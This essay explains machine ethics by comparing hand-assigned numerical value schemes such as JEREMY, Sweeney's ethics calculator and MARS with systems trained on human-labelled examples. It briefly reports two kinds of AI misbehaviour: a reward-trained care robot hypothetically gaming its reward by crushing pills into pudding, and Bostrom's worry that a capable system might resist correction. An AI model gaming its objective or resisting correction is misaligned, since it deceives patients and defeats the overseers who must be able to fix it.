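# Programming Ethical Values as Numbers or Teaching Them by Example

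## What it means to program a value and what it means to teach one

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy, try to build computers and robots that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. Some write the moral part of the program directly, often by assigning numbers to actions and results, such as a certain number of points off for a harm and another for a broken promise. Others collect human judgements about many examples and let a learning program adjust itself until its output matches them.

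Both groups want to install an ethical constraint, meaning a limit someone places on a system's actions for moral reasons, as distinct from the system's goal. A delivery robot's goal is to deliver parcels, and one constraint is that it must not knock anyone over on the way. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) expect engineers to treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program, and then to decide whether each one is hard or soft. The program never violates a hard constraint, but it may stretch a soft one for the sake of something else. Philosophers draw much the same line between absolute duties and prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty stands against them.

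### A patient refuses a pill

Suppose a care robot reminds a patient to take her medicine, and she refuses. The robot can accept her refusal or override it by calling a nurse to give the dose anyway. The designer foresaw this situation and wrote a table with two rows.

| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| The patient misses a dose | −5 |
| The robot overrides a refusal | −3 |

Each entry is a hand-assigned value, a number that a designer chooses for an action, an outcome or a duty. The program adds up the entries that apply to each option and takes the option with the higher total. Since −3 is higher than −5, the robot overrides the patient's refusal, whether the pill is a vitamin or a heart drug that the patient cannot safely skip, because the table doesn't distinguish between them. A human carer would treat the kind of medicine as a morally relevant feature, a property of the situation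 that ought to affect the decision. The program can't take it into account until somebody notices the omission and adds a row. If that row gives a missed vitamin −1, the robot accepts a refusal of the vitamin but still calls the nurse for the heart drug.

A designer who does not want to write a row for every drug can use weights, which are numbers that set how much each consideration counts relative to the others when the program adds them up. Suppose a pharmacist grades the harm of missing each drug from 0 to 5, an override always counts as 3, and the program multiplies each figure by its weight before comparing them. With both weights at 1, the vitamin and the heart drug come out as before. If the designer raises the weight on refusals to 2, every override counts as 6, which is more than the worst possible missed dose, so the robot never overrides anybody. A designer who wants that result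 on principle, because she thinks nobody should force medicine on an adult who is able to refuse it, can more simply make the ban a hard constraint by removing overriding from the list of options.

To teach the same robot by example, the designer collects a few hundred refusals, each with a note of the drug, what the patient said and whether she seemed confused. Nurses sort the cases into those where an override would be acceptable and those where it would not. This sorting is human classification, and each verdict attached to a case is a training label. A learning program, perhaps a neural network, then adjusts its internal numbers until its output agrees with most of the labels. If the nurses approved of overriding for heart drugs and disapproved of it for vitamins, the trained program may well separate the two without anyone having written a row. It will also classify the refusal of a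 sleeping pill that appeared in none of the cases. Generalisation is how a rule or a trained system treats cases that its makers did not specify or show it.

Nobody wrote down the trained program's rule for when to override a patient, though. It may have learned to respond to the seriousness of the drug. But if the heart patients in the sample were also the confused ones, a program that had learned to respond to confusion would match the labels just as well. That program would override a confused patient who declines a vitamin and accept a lucid patient's refusal of a heart drug. Some ethicists would prefer it, and the labels can't settle which program is better because both fit them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), explains that, in general, a learner needs consistent labels and case descriptions that contain the right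 properties, and even then it may learn the wrong rule or fail to extend the right one.

The designer could also put her two numbers, −5 and −3, into a reward function, which is a rule that gives a learning agent a number for each step. Training pushes the agent to increase the total. After practising on thousands of simulated patients, the robot acts on whatever habits earned high totals, without looking anything up. Those habits may include things that nobody listed, such as asking again after lunch, when people refuse less often, or crushing the pill into the pudding, which neither number penalizes.

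Wendell Wallach, one of the founders of machine ethics, has used a very similar case to argue for direct programming. In Yale Scientific's version, a robot looking after old people has little autonomy and meets few kinds of situation, so its designers can anticipate a patient who refuses medication and program the response. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) argues that a machine needs some capacity of its own to assess moral problems once its autonomy, and the range of moral considerations it has to respond to, outgrow what its designers can list in advance. The vitamin is a small reason to think that point may come early, because refusing medicine looks like one situation that is easy to cover with one row.

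### From Bentham to value loading

The idea that a moral judgement could be a sum is much older than computers. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published a procedure for calculating it. Someone judging an act estimates the pleasures and pains it will bring to each person affected, measuring each by its intensity, duration, certainty and a few other criteria, then totals the pleasures and the pains across everyone and sees which is larger. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, but a computer could, and JEREMY, an early machine ethics program, is named after him.

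In his robot stories of the 1940s, Isaac Asimov gave robots ranked laws rather than numerical weights. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Because the first law always outranks the second, a robot may not injure someone to obey an order, however important the order is. Wallach recounts how this goes wrong in the stories: laws conflict, people give competing commands, and a robot has to know a great deal about human motives and exceptions before it can apply even the first law sensibly. In 1985 Asimov added a law above the other three that forbids harm to humanity, but the dilemmas remained. Roger Clarke reviewed the stories in the 1990s and suggested that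 an engineer might well conclude from them that laws are not an effective way to design a moral robot.

Machine ethics became a recognisable field in the 2000s. Allen and colleagues trace its computational experiments to Peter Danielson's 1992 work on virtuous robots in simulated games. They also describe a 2005 symposium that already covered both methods. One team presented a way to mechanise the logic of obligation, and another presented a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions. *Artificial morality* (2005), by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wallach, set out the vocabulary that most of the field still uses.

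A top-down approach encodes a moral theory or a set of principles directly. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), drawing on a later book by Wallach and Allen, explains that this approach assumes people can state the principles explicitly, programmers can express them in code, and following them amounts to acting ethically. Each assumption can fail separately. For example, the two-row table can be stated and coded, but following it does not amount to acting ethically whenever the pill is a vitamin. In a bottom-up approach, the system acquires moral behaviour from data or experience, such as by learning from examples or through simulated evolution, and needs no complete moral framework at the start. A hybrid approach combines the two.

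Allen has argued that people are hybrids themselves. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), he described moral agency as a mixture of processes on different time scales. A person can ask some questions before acting, but must return to others afterwards in the hope of doing better next time. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) grants that the mixture is a practical teaching strategy but denies that it amounts to genuine ethical reasoning. That may be right, but Allen and colleagues had been careful not to claim otherwise. They described the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents, and left open whether any machine could be one.

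The early field leaned towards direct programming. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 48 systems that had been built or described in enough detail to build. Most were top-down, and a little under a quarter were hybrids. Systems that learn from examples have since had larger data sets to train on. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives Delphi as its example of the bottom-up approach. Delphi is a language model that learned from 1.7 million human annotations of everyday moral situations.

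In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how the makers of an AI far more capable than themselves could get it to pursue their goals. He called this the value-loading problem. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists the options he considered. The first is writing the values in by hand. The others include artificial evolution, reinforcement learning (training by reward), letting the system accumulate values in roughly the way people seem to, and giving it temporary values until it understands enough to receive the real ones. The designer of the care robot can always fix a mistake by adding a row later, but Bostrom worried that a sufficiently capable system might be able to resist correction.

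In a reply reproduced in the same summary, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that Bostrom had made the problem look much harder than it is. Davis thought an AI able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of what they consider moral, and he saw little difficulty in getting it to comply once it had that grasp. He proposed naming a collection of admirable people, all dead, and instructing the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Davis has a good case on the first point, since programs such as Delphi do predict a fair amount of everyday moral opinion. His second point is weaker, because a program can predict disapproval perfectly and still act on other goals. Someone has to make the program act on its predictions, and Bostrom was asking how to do that.

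### Two questions inside one

The choice between numbers and examples involves two questions that a designer can answer separately. The first is whether to choose the numbers directly or estimate them from other people's judgements. The second is whether the program looks up the numbers each time it decides, or whether they only shape a learner during training and play no direct part afterwards. The answers can be combined in four ways, and people have built systems of each kind.

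| | The program looks the number up at each decision | The number shapes a learner during training |
|---|---|---|
| **A designer chooses it** | A home robot that scores actions against Asimov's laws | A survey chatbot with a penalty for interrupting |
| **People's judgements supply it** | A kidney exchange with weights from a public survey | Delphi |

The home robot works much like the one with the medicine table. As Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) describe in *Computational Machine Ethics*, it gives each possible action a value between −5 and 5 under each of the three laws, sums the values and performs the action with the highest total. When asked to order food, it checks stored information about the person's health before deciding whether to comply. The chatbot had to collect survey answers from people who were busy playing a game. Its designers set a penalty for asking a question while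 the player was absorbed, and the program learned from the penalties when to speak. Researchers have applied the same design to language models. *MoralReason* (2025) reviews 2024 work by Tennant and colleagues, who wrote utilitarian and duty-based ethics as separate reward functions and trained a model on them.

In a kidney exchange, a program matches donors with patients using weights that a committee would normally set. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) instead gave the program weights estimated from the public's choices between patients. The program does the same kind of arithmetic with either set of weights.

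The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" do not match these combinations neatly, and the literature uses them inconsistently. Zhong and colleagues separate the source of a system's ethical guidance from the way it reaches decisions, which is close to the split made here. Their survey lists the chatbot under rules when classifying sources and under bottom-up learning when classifying methods, and they say that the boundary between bottom-up and hybrid depends on who is drawing it. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give as their example of a hybrid a system that learns how good or bad outcomes are and then applies a moral theory to those figures, which is roughly the kidney exchange's position in the table. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* uses the terms even more loosely, since its examples of the top-down approach include CIVICS,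 which tests how language models handle social issues in different languages and cultures but does not program any principles into them.

Machines can also learn people's judgements from their behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what people do and infers a reward function that would explain it. An agent can then be trained to increase that reward, so numbers learned from examples are used to guide further learning. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses such methods as a possible way to avoid stating moral principles at all. *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) identifies two weaknesses in the conventional version. The agent adopts the person's reward function as its own, so a robot that learned of a patient's fondness for sweets would seek sweets for itself. The method also assumes that the person behaves optimally, which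 is untrue of a patient who keeps forgetting her heart drug.

### What is left of the difference

A trained network consists almost entirely of numbers, often many millions of them, and its makers chose hardly any by hand. The −5 in the medicine table records somebody's judgement about missed doses, so it comes from a person just as a nurse's label does. The presence of numbers therefore does little to distinguish programming a value from teaching one. The more important differences are who or what does the generalising, who can inspect the result, and what it takes to change it.

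With a table, the designer generalises in advance. "Every missed dose costs 5" is a poor generalisation, but the program applies it to any pill in the cupboard. Allen and colleagues say such a system achieves "bounded morality", meaning that it behaves inoffensively as long as the situations it meets fit the constraints its designers predicted. With a learner, the training procedure generalises from whatever the examples have in common. Zhong and colleagues count it as an advantage that learners can reach a conclusion in novel situations, while Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that learners may not extrapolate reliably. Both can be right, because a trained program nearly always returns some answer to a new case, but the answer may be poor. Some systems combine the two approaches. GenEth, for example, works out explicit rules from ethicists' verdicts on cases, so the machine generalises and people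 can still read the rules.

The best argument for hand-written schemes is that people can inspect them. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) credits the top-down approach with transparency and control, and faults the bottom-up approach for absorbing any bias in the training data. Dennis and Fisher checked a robot that ranked its possible tasks by Asimov's laws. They used a model checker, software that works through every state a program can reach, to try every combination of rankings for two or three available tasks. Whenever the robot chose a task that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or the second. They suggest that no comparable proof is available at present for a purely trained system, though engineers can still test one.

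But people can read a scheme without understanding it, and the best evidence comes from the same paper. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home they programmed to evacuate people in a fire. In their simplified version, having the lights on was worth −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe was worth 10. At night the house needed to switch on the lights so that people could see their way out. If the house had simply added the values, evacuation would have scored 9 and doing nothing 0, so it would have evacuated everyone. Instead it applied the doctrine of double effect, an old principle from Catholic theology. One of its conditions is that a bad effect must never be the means to a good one. Having the lights on counted as a slightly bad effect and was the means of getting people out, so the program ruled the evacuation impermissible.

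Every number in that model was visible, as was the rule, yet the people who wrote it missed the consequence even though they specialized in checking ethical programs. They conclude that having the people a system affects review and approve its values is not enough. The example makes legibility somewhat less valuable, because a person who can read each entry in a table must still work out what the entries do in combination, and nobody had done that in time. It doesn't show that trained systems are better, since a trained house could fail in the same way without anyone being able to say why.

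Even the repair was not as simple as adding a row. The team could not agree on a fix when the problem first came up. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a further result of the lights being on, so that the cost no longer lies on the path to safety. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that repairs to hand-written schemes also accumulate: if a program is to follow its rules strictly, someone must amend a rule for every exception, and the rule becomes extremely long. Still, the designer who dislikes what her robot does about vitamins can change one entry and say which patients the change will affect. The team with the trained robot has to find more refusals, ask nurses to label them and train the program again. It then has to retest the heart-drug cases, because the new training may have changed those verdicts.

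## Ethical schemes that add up hand-assigned numbers

The medicine table covered one decision by one robot. Several people have tried to build similar schemes for moral decisions in general, with numbers chosen in advance and a total for each option. The simplest is JEREMY, which a philosopher and two computer scientists wrote to test whether a machine could follow Bentham's theory.

### A party in a shared flat

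*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains how the program JEREMY works. The user types in an action and the name of somebody it affects. She picks one of five descriptions of how that person would feel, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three descriptions of how likely the feeling is. She repeats this for everyone affected and for every action she is considering. The program turns the five feelings into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the three likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies each person's two numbers, adds up the products for each action and displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

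Suppose X wants a quiet evening at home on Saturday, but X's flatmate Y wants to hold a birthday party there. If they hold the party, X will very likely be somewhat displeased, and Y is somewhat likely to enjoy it very much. If they don't, X will very likely be somewhat pleased, and there is a small chance that Y will be very upset.

| | X | Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the party | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.2 |
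| Keep the flat quiet | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | 0.4 |

JEREMY recommends the quiet evening. If its makers had instead scored the two extreme feelings at 3 and −3, the party would have totaled 0.7 and the quiet evening 0.2. JEREMY would then have recommended the party, even though the flatmates' feelings and the user's input were the same.

Doubling all five numbers would leave every verdict unchanged. The verdict here depends on how many times more "very pleasurable" counts than "somewhat pleasurable". JEREMY's scale makes it twice as much, and Anderson and colleagues give no argument for that figure. With any ratio above about 2.3, the party scores higher. The verdict is just as sensitive to the likelihoods, and few people could say whether "somewhat likely" means 0.5 or 0.6. The two options tie if "very likely" drops to 0.7, if "somewhat likely" rises to 0.6, or if "not very likely"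 rises to 0.3. Any further change in the same direction makes the party score higher.

A utilitarian can reply that the problem is crude measurement, not the theory. If Y's enjoyment really is worth three times X's irritation, then 3 is the right number and the party is the right answer. That's fair, but the program has to use some number, and nobody has a way to measure the right one. The choice of scale does no harm in some cases. If both flatmates would enjoy the party more than a quiet evening, with the same likelihoods, any scale that ranks the feelings correctly will recommend the party. The size of the numbers matters mainly when people's interests conflict, which is when somebody is most likely to want an ethics program. A more cautious design would recompute the totals on several scales and warn the user if the recommendation changed.

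Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of such a program might follow Bentham's theory better than a person does, since it would do the arithmetic strictly, favour nobody and evaluate every possible action. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes further and claims that a machine's calculation of utility is more reliable than human moral arithmetic could ever be. A machine is probably more reliable at the multiplication, but JEREMY gives different answers on the two scales even though its arithmetic is correct on both. The actual program also evaluates only the actions the user types in, so it would never suggest an option the user left out, such as ending the party at ten.

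Anderson and colleagues give a different reason for being dissatisfied with JEREMY. They think an ethical theory should be consistent, complete and practical, and should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They believe Bentham's theory, which they call hedonistic act utilitarianism, can meet the first three requirements but not the fourth, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They moved on to W.D. and MedEthEx, programs that balance several duties and learn from cases how to settle conflicts between them.

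### Sweeney's ethics calculator

Sean Sweeney, working independently and unpaid, has attempted a much larger calculation. *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI* (2023) describes the first version. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Sweeney wants such an AI to be able to calculate which of its options is most ethical. He defines this as the option with the most expected long-term value, where value is roughly whatever supports life and positive experiences. Like JEREMY, the scheme is utilitarian, but it also counts respect for people's rights.

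The calculator uses lists of "value builds" (improvements) and "value destructions" (losses). Sweeney tries to keep the lists short by treating other harms as combinations of the listed ones. Arson, for example, involves at least destroying property and violating property rights, and it may involve pain or death. Each item has its own method for calculating its weight. The calculator finds each option's builds and destructions, totals their weights and recommends the option with the best result.

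Before adding up the effects, the calculator removes any that the people affected would not want counted. Sweeney imagines a switch that kills one person if flipped and gives everyone in the world a pinch if not. Together, billions of pinches might outweigh one life. He expects that a large fraction of people would rather take the pinch than have a death on their conscience, so the calculator should leave their pain out. This answers a standard objection to adding up small harms, but somebody has to estimate what billions of people would want.

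In the first version, the calculator always scored doing nothing as zero and compared every other option with it. Sweeney did this to avoid counting the same thing twice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drowning man's life is worth 100 and that rescuing him would cause injuries worth 150. The rescue then scores −50 against 0 for doing nothing, and the calculator recommends against it. If the man's death also counted against doing nothing, that option would score −100 and the calculator would recommend the rescue, because it had counted his life as both a gain and a loss. In January 2024 Sweeney changed the scoring. The lists no longer contain opposites, so the death counts as a loss under doing nothing, which scores −100, and the rescue gets no credit for saving the man and scores −150. Doing nothing still scores 50 higher, so the recommendation is the same.

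By March 2024, when he posted *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator to Align an AGI to*, Sweeney had merged the lists into one with 55 entries. They range from threats to humanity's survival to emotional pain, a plant dying and "errors of thought". Some double counting may remain. His likely entries for arson are damaged property, a violated property right, a breach of conscience and a bad example to others. Although these could all be separate effects, most serious wrongs involve a breach of conscience and a bad example, so including those two entries makes wrongdoing in general count as more harmful, just as a higher weight would. A designer can therefore influence the verdicts by deciding how finely to divide a harm, before choosing any numbers.

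Sweeney chose the relative weights by "feel" to match his own ethical intuitions. He made rights count heavily because he fears an AGI that would violate them on a massive scale for the greater good. He also made pain count at least 1,000 times as much as pleasure, and put both on scales that rise by a factor of ten or more at each step. If "very" is one step above "somewhat" for the two flatmates, their pleasures score 1 and 10, and their displeasures −1,000 and −10,000. The party then scores −795 and the quiet evening about −1,999, so the party wins. JEREMY with extremes of ±3 also recommended the party, mainly because Y might have a wonderful time. On Sweeney's scale, Y's enjoyment adds only 5, and the party wins because it avoids a small chance that Y will be very upset.

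Sweeney relied heavily on the trolley problem, a family of invented cases that philosophers use to compare ways of causing or allowing deaths. In one version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Under Sweeney's scheme, the bystander should not turn it, because killing the one violates his rights, whereas letting the five die does not, in Sweeney's view, violate theirs. He allows that the case may be different for the trolley's driver, who might violate the five people's rights by running them over.

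In the footbridge version, the person whose death would save the five stands on a bridge above the track. Sweeney estimates, as a percentage, how far each person is already "in harm's way". Somebody on a connected track is largely in harm's way, while somebody on the bridge hardly is. He gives more weight to the right to life of people who are less in harm's way. He thinks people would waste effort protecting themselves, and trust each other less, if anyone could endanger them at any time for the greater good. He admits that the percentages are somewhat arbitrary.

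A later post, *Developing a Calculable Conscience for AI*, repeats the equation he came up with for the weight of a person's right to life:

w = 1,000,000 × (1 − h × c) / (1 + 9,999 × h)

Here h is the fraction to which the person is in harm's way, c is her share of responsibility for being there, and one unit of w is worth roughly one typical life. If she bears no responsibility, her right to life weighs a million when h is 0 and 100 when h is 1. The weight is already down to about 9,900 at h = 0.01, so moving her from 0% to 1% in harm's way removes 99% of it. It is hard to see how anyone would tell those two percentages apart in practice.

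### Adding only within a rank

Sweeney uses very large weights to stop small benefits from outweighing rights. Another way is to avoid adding the two together, as in the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS), which Badea (2022) describes in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*. The designer lists the values that matter in a situation and sorts them into layers by importance. Each action scores 1 for a value it promotes, −1 for a value it goes against and 0 for a value it doesn't affect. In the additive version, MARS totals the scores within the top layer and looks at the next layer only if the options tie. Philosophers call this ordering lexical priority, meaning that no amount of a lower consideration outweighs any amount of a higher one.

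Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to survive. Carla, who is also diabetic, has some in her house, and Hal could take it without her knowledge. The values are Hal's life, Carla's life, and property. A selfish Hal puts only his own life in the top layer, so he takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives in the top layer and property below them. Taking the insulin scores 1 for his life and −1 for hers, and leaving it scores the reverse. Both options total 0, so the property layer breaks the tie and he leaves the insulin.

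Unlike JEREMY, MARS takes the moral ranking as a separate input. A reader can see from Hal's layers whose life comes first, but could know all of JEREMY's numbers without noticing that they make one great pleasure equal to two mild ones. Ranking the values does not remove the problem of scale, however. The egalitarian Hal leaves the insulin only because the danger to Carla's life scores exactly as much as the rescue of his own, which leaves the decision to the property layer. Badea describes Hal's need as urgent and Carla as endangered, and lets designers use fractions for partial effects. If the effect on Carla's life counts for half as much, taking the insulin scores 0.5 in the top layer and leaving it scores −0.5. Hal then takes it, and the property layer has no effect.

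The designer must also choose a method of comparison. They can give the values within a layer different weights, look only at violations, or treat a whole layer as satisfied once an action promotes anything in it. Badea says these methods can lead to vastly different results and regards this as a strength, because it lets MARS represent many moral outlooks. That is useful for exploring moral outlooks, but somebody who has to ship a robot must still choose a setting without guidance from MARS.

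### Why people still like them

Hand-assigned schemes have advantages, most of which hold even if the numbers are wrong. One is consistency, meaning that identical cases get identical verdicts. JEREMY gives the same recommendation every time it receives the same descriptions, and swapping the names X and Y makes no difference. If Y were the user's best friend, a human adviser might lean towards the party without noticing. The program can't do that, although a user who likes Y can still exaggerate the disappointment.

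A consistent calculator can also be unfair. In a footnote, Sweeney writes that the value of a human life in his calculator will probably include a person's potential for earning money and "cuteness/attractiveness". Such a calculator would treat identical people identically, but it would consistently value poor people below otherwise similar rich ones.

Another advantage is that anyone can read the entries and object to them. When a program adds up numbers, the list of numbers it added explains its verdict. The flatmates can see that the quiet evening won by 0.2, and that Y's possible disappointment lowered its score by only 0.4 because the user called it unlikely. If Y protests that she would almost certainly be very upset, the user can change that likelihood to 0.8. The quiet evening then drops to −0.8 and the party wins. Each term in JEREMY's sum contributes separately, so anyone can work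 out the effect of changing it. The smart home's numbers were just as readable, but its program did not simply add them up. Sweeney's calculator falls in between, because a single fact, such as how much danger somebody is in, can change several weights at once.

A designer who finds a bad verdict can also change a number and rerun all her old cases, but she can't tell from the verdict alone which number to change. Suppose everyone agrees that the flatmates should have held the party. She can get that result by raising the extremes to 3, or by raising "somewhat likely" to 0.7. Suppose JEREMY must then choose between an unlikely great pleasure and a somewhat likely mild one. With the original numbers, the mild pleasure scores higher, by 0.5 to 0.4. With the extremes at 3, the great pleasure scores higher, by 0.6 to 0.5, and with the higher likelihood the mild one does, by 0.7 to 0.4. Because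 the two repairs give different answers here, she needs more verdicts to choose between them. Collecting enough verdicts to settle every number is close to estimating the numbers from human judgements, which is how other designers start.

Sweeney also argues in *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator to Align an AGI to* that people rarely notice contradictions in their ethics until they apply those ethics to a wide range of cases, and that working with explicit numbers exposes the contradictions before an AGI acts on them. He wants researchers to pursue trained systems in parallel, but has also written that accuracy above 90% would not reassure him about letting an AGI loose. He has a point, since the remaining 10% could include the worst mistakes, but his own calculator has no accuracy figure to compare.

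### Fitting the numbers to one's own intuitions

In *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, Sweeney reports that the calculator has given no wildly counterintuitive results in the admittedly very few cases he has tried. He chose the weights to match his intuitions, and used trolley problems to work those intuitions out, so the calculator's agreement with him about trolleys shows little except that suitable weights exist. Many people think the bystander should turn the trolley, and the same framework could produce their answer too, since Sweeney notes that the mathematics could represent other ways of handling the case, such as treating the bystander like the driver.

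The bystander case also does little to determine what the weights should be. If we leave out the effects on conscience, which Sweeney also counts, and treat each death as a harm of 1 and the violation of a right to life as a harm of w, then turning the trolley does 1 + w of harm and leaving it does 5. The calculator will therefore leave it whenever w is greater than 4. Sweeney's equation gives at least 100 for a person on the side track who bears no responsibility for being there, but a weight of 5 would have matched his intuition equally well. If there were fifty people on the main track, the bystander should turn the trolley under a weight of 5 but not under a weight of 100. Sweeney believes that the weights can vary only within limited ranges before the results become obviously counterintuitive. He may be right about the extremes, but narrowing the ranges much would require a great many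 cases and a clear intuition about each.

Badea has a version of the same difficulty. MARS can reproduce the results of several earlier systems, but only after someone selects the method of comparison that produces them. This is a good way to find out which moral ranking leads to a given verdict, but it provides much less evidence that the ranking is correct, because a different ranking could just as easily have produced a different verdict.

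Agreement with intuition can still be a test of an ethical scheme if the scheme has a real chance of failing. Anderson and colleagues compared Bentham's theory with the views of ethicists who had played no part in setting JEREMY's numbers. They found that the theory failed and stopped relying on it alone. Sweeney's plan to look for "crazy" results could also reveal a failure. His examples include a recommendation to imprison millions of people from an ethnic group to prevent future conflicts, and a rule that a self-driving car must always sacrifice its passenger, even for a pedestrian who jumped in front of it on purpose. It would be an important discovery if no set of weights avoided all such results, a possibility Sweeney lists among the weaknesses of his approach.

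But when Sweeney finds a crazy result, he intends to adjust the weights until it goes away, and that case can then no longer count as evidence for the calculator. He has already done something similar. In *Developing a Calculable Conscience for AI*, he explains that the right-to-life equation had missed some of his intuitions. He picked new numbers for its successor, a "conscience calculator", by asking how many innocent deaths it felt right to allow before killing a guilty person instead.

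Moral philosophers do something similar, and many think it is the best method available. In what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a person goes back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising whichever seems less secure. But the revision has to go both ways, so the author should sometimes keep the number and give up the intuition. If he always changes the numbers instead, the calculator only records what he already thought. That record could show him where he contradicts himself, but it would give nobody else a reason to install the calculator.

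A reader of Sweeney's first post proposed a better check. Courts award civil damages for many kinds of harm, and the reader thought a good model of harm should predict their rough size. Sweeney replied that he had looked only at criminal sentences so far. He did not expect a calculator built on his own values to agree particularly well with civil damages, though he thought a version with less emphasis on self-esteem might. Damages often include lost wages and vary between legal systems, so they do not measure wrongness, and a mismatch would not refute him. But the people who set them have never seen his calculator, so if it had predicted their awards, that would have been much better evidence than his trolley results.

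The same reader objected that the calculator counts sadistic and masochistic pleasure as a loss of value, though plenty of apparently sane people enjoy both. Sweeney answered that he meant only pleasure in pain that comes with self-loathing. That distinction may be sensible, but without an independent way to detect self-loathing, nothing those people report about their own experience could show that the calculator is wrong.

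Any author could run an easier test by writing down their own verdicts on fifty new cases, fixing the weights, running the program and counting the disagreements. Sweeney's calculator was not ready for this test in March 2024, when he told readers that the code ran but that they shouldn't trust its outputs.

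## What a fixed scale of numbers can and cannot represent

Sweeney can adjust his weights until his calculator matches his moral judgments only if some set of weights produces those judgments. Such a set exists for many moral views, and simple mathematics explains why.

Suppose a designer can rank a finite list of options from best to worst, with ties allowed. The ranking can be based on a moral theory, a religious text or intuition, but it has to be complete and consistent. Complete means that for any two options, she considers one better or both equally good. Consistent means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. She can then score each option by counting how many others it beats. With ten options and no ties, the best scores 9 and the worst 0. A program that picks the highest score will always choose an option she ranks highest.

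These scores record only an order. The designer could change the 9 to 900 without changing any choice, as long as the outcome of each option is certain. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the scores matter. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions a person's preferences among gambles must meet for numbers to represent them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) sets out the four conditions. Two are completeness and consistency. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

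A program can reproduce a person's ranking of every gamble by giving each outcome a number and averaging them, weighting each number by its outcome's probability, if and only if her preferences meet all four conditions. Her preferences then determine everything about the scale except its zero and its unit, which she can choose freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. So if JEREMY's users had preferences of this kind, there would be a right answer to whether "very pleasurable" should count as 2 or 3.

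It is also easier to find a number for each option than for each feature. Suppose two patients share a room and the care robot can bring either of them a biscuit. The designer thinks it best that both get a biscuit, second best that neither does, and worst that only one does. She can score the options 2, 1 and 0. But if her program adds up a separate value for each biscuit, no values will produce this ranking. One biscuit alone is worse than none, so each value must be below zero, yet two biscuits are better than none, so the same values must add up to more than zero. She can fix this by adding a value for unequal treatment. If each biscuit counts 1 and unequal treatment counts −3, the totals are 2 for both, 0 for neither and −2 for one.

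### Turning duties into numbers

Philosophers have a general version of that repair. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialize" a rival theory is to rank outcomes so that consequentialism judges the same acts to be right. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's method, which is to count whatever features of an act matter in the rival theory as part of the outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

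The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses the example of the belief that people should keep the Ten Commandments because God wills it. A consequentialist version of this belief ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below those in which she doesn't. It forbids the same lies and murders but gives a different reason for forbidding them. A believer would object to the change of reason, but a designer who only wants the right behaviour has less reason to object.

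Some duties cannot be represented just by adding an entry to a table of values. Most people think Abe should not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. If every broken promise counts −1, keeping his word scores −2 and breaking it scores −1, so breaking it ranks higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that consequentializers usually respond by giving each agent his own ranking. If Abe's own breach counts −3 in his table, keeping his word scores −2 and breaking it scores −3, so keeping it ranks higher. In Bert's table, Bert's own breaches count −3 instead. A robot can easily store such a table, with one column for who did what. But if Abe could prevent four other breaches by breaking his promise, keeping it would score −4 and breaking it would still score −3. A designer who wants Abe to keep his promise however many breaches he could prevent therefore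 needs something stronger than a finite penalty.

Dreier and others have suggested that every moral theory, or every plausible one, can be restated as a form of consequentialism. Brown disagrees, even though he defines consequentialism as broadly as he can. His definition has three conditions, agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance, and for each one he describes theories that violate it. Giving Abe and Bert separate tables abandons agent neutrality, though a designer may not care whether philosophers still call the result consequentialism.

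Moral dilemmas are more of a practical problem. On some views, a person who has made two incompatible promises does wrong whichever one she breaks. A program that picks the option with the highest total can't reproduce that verdict, because some option on a finite list always has the highest total. The program can select which promise the robot should break, but somebody has to add a separate warning if the robot is also supposed to report that it did wrong.

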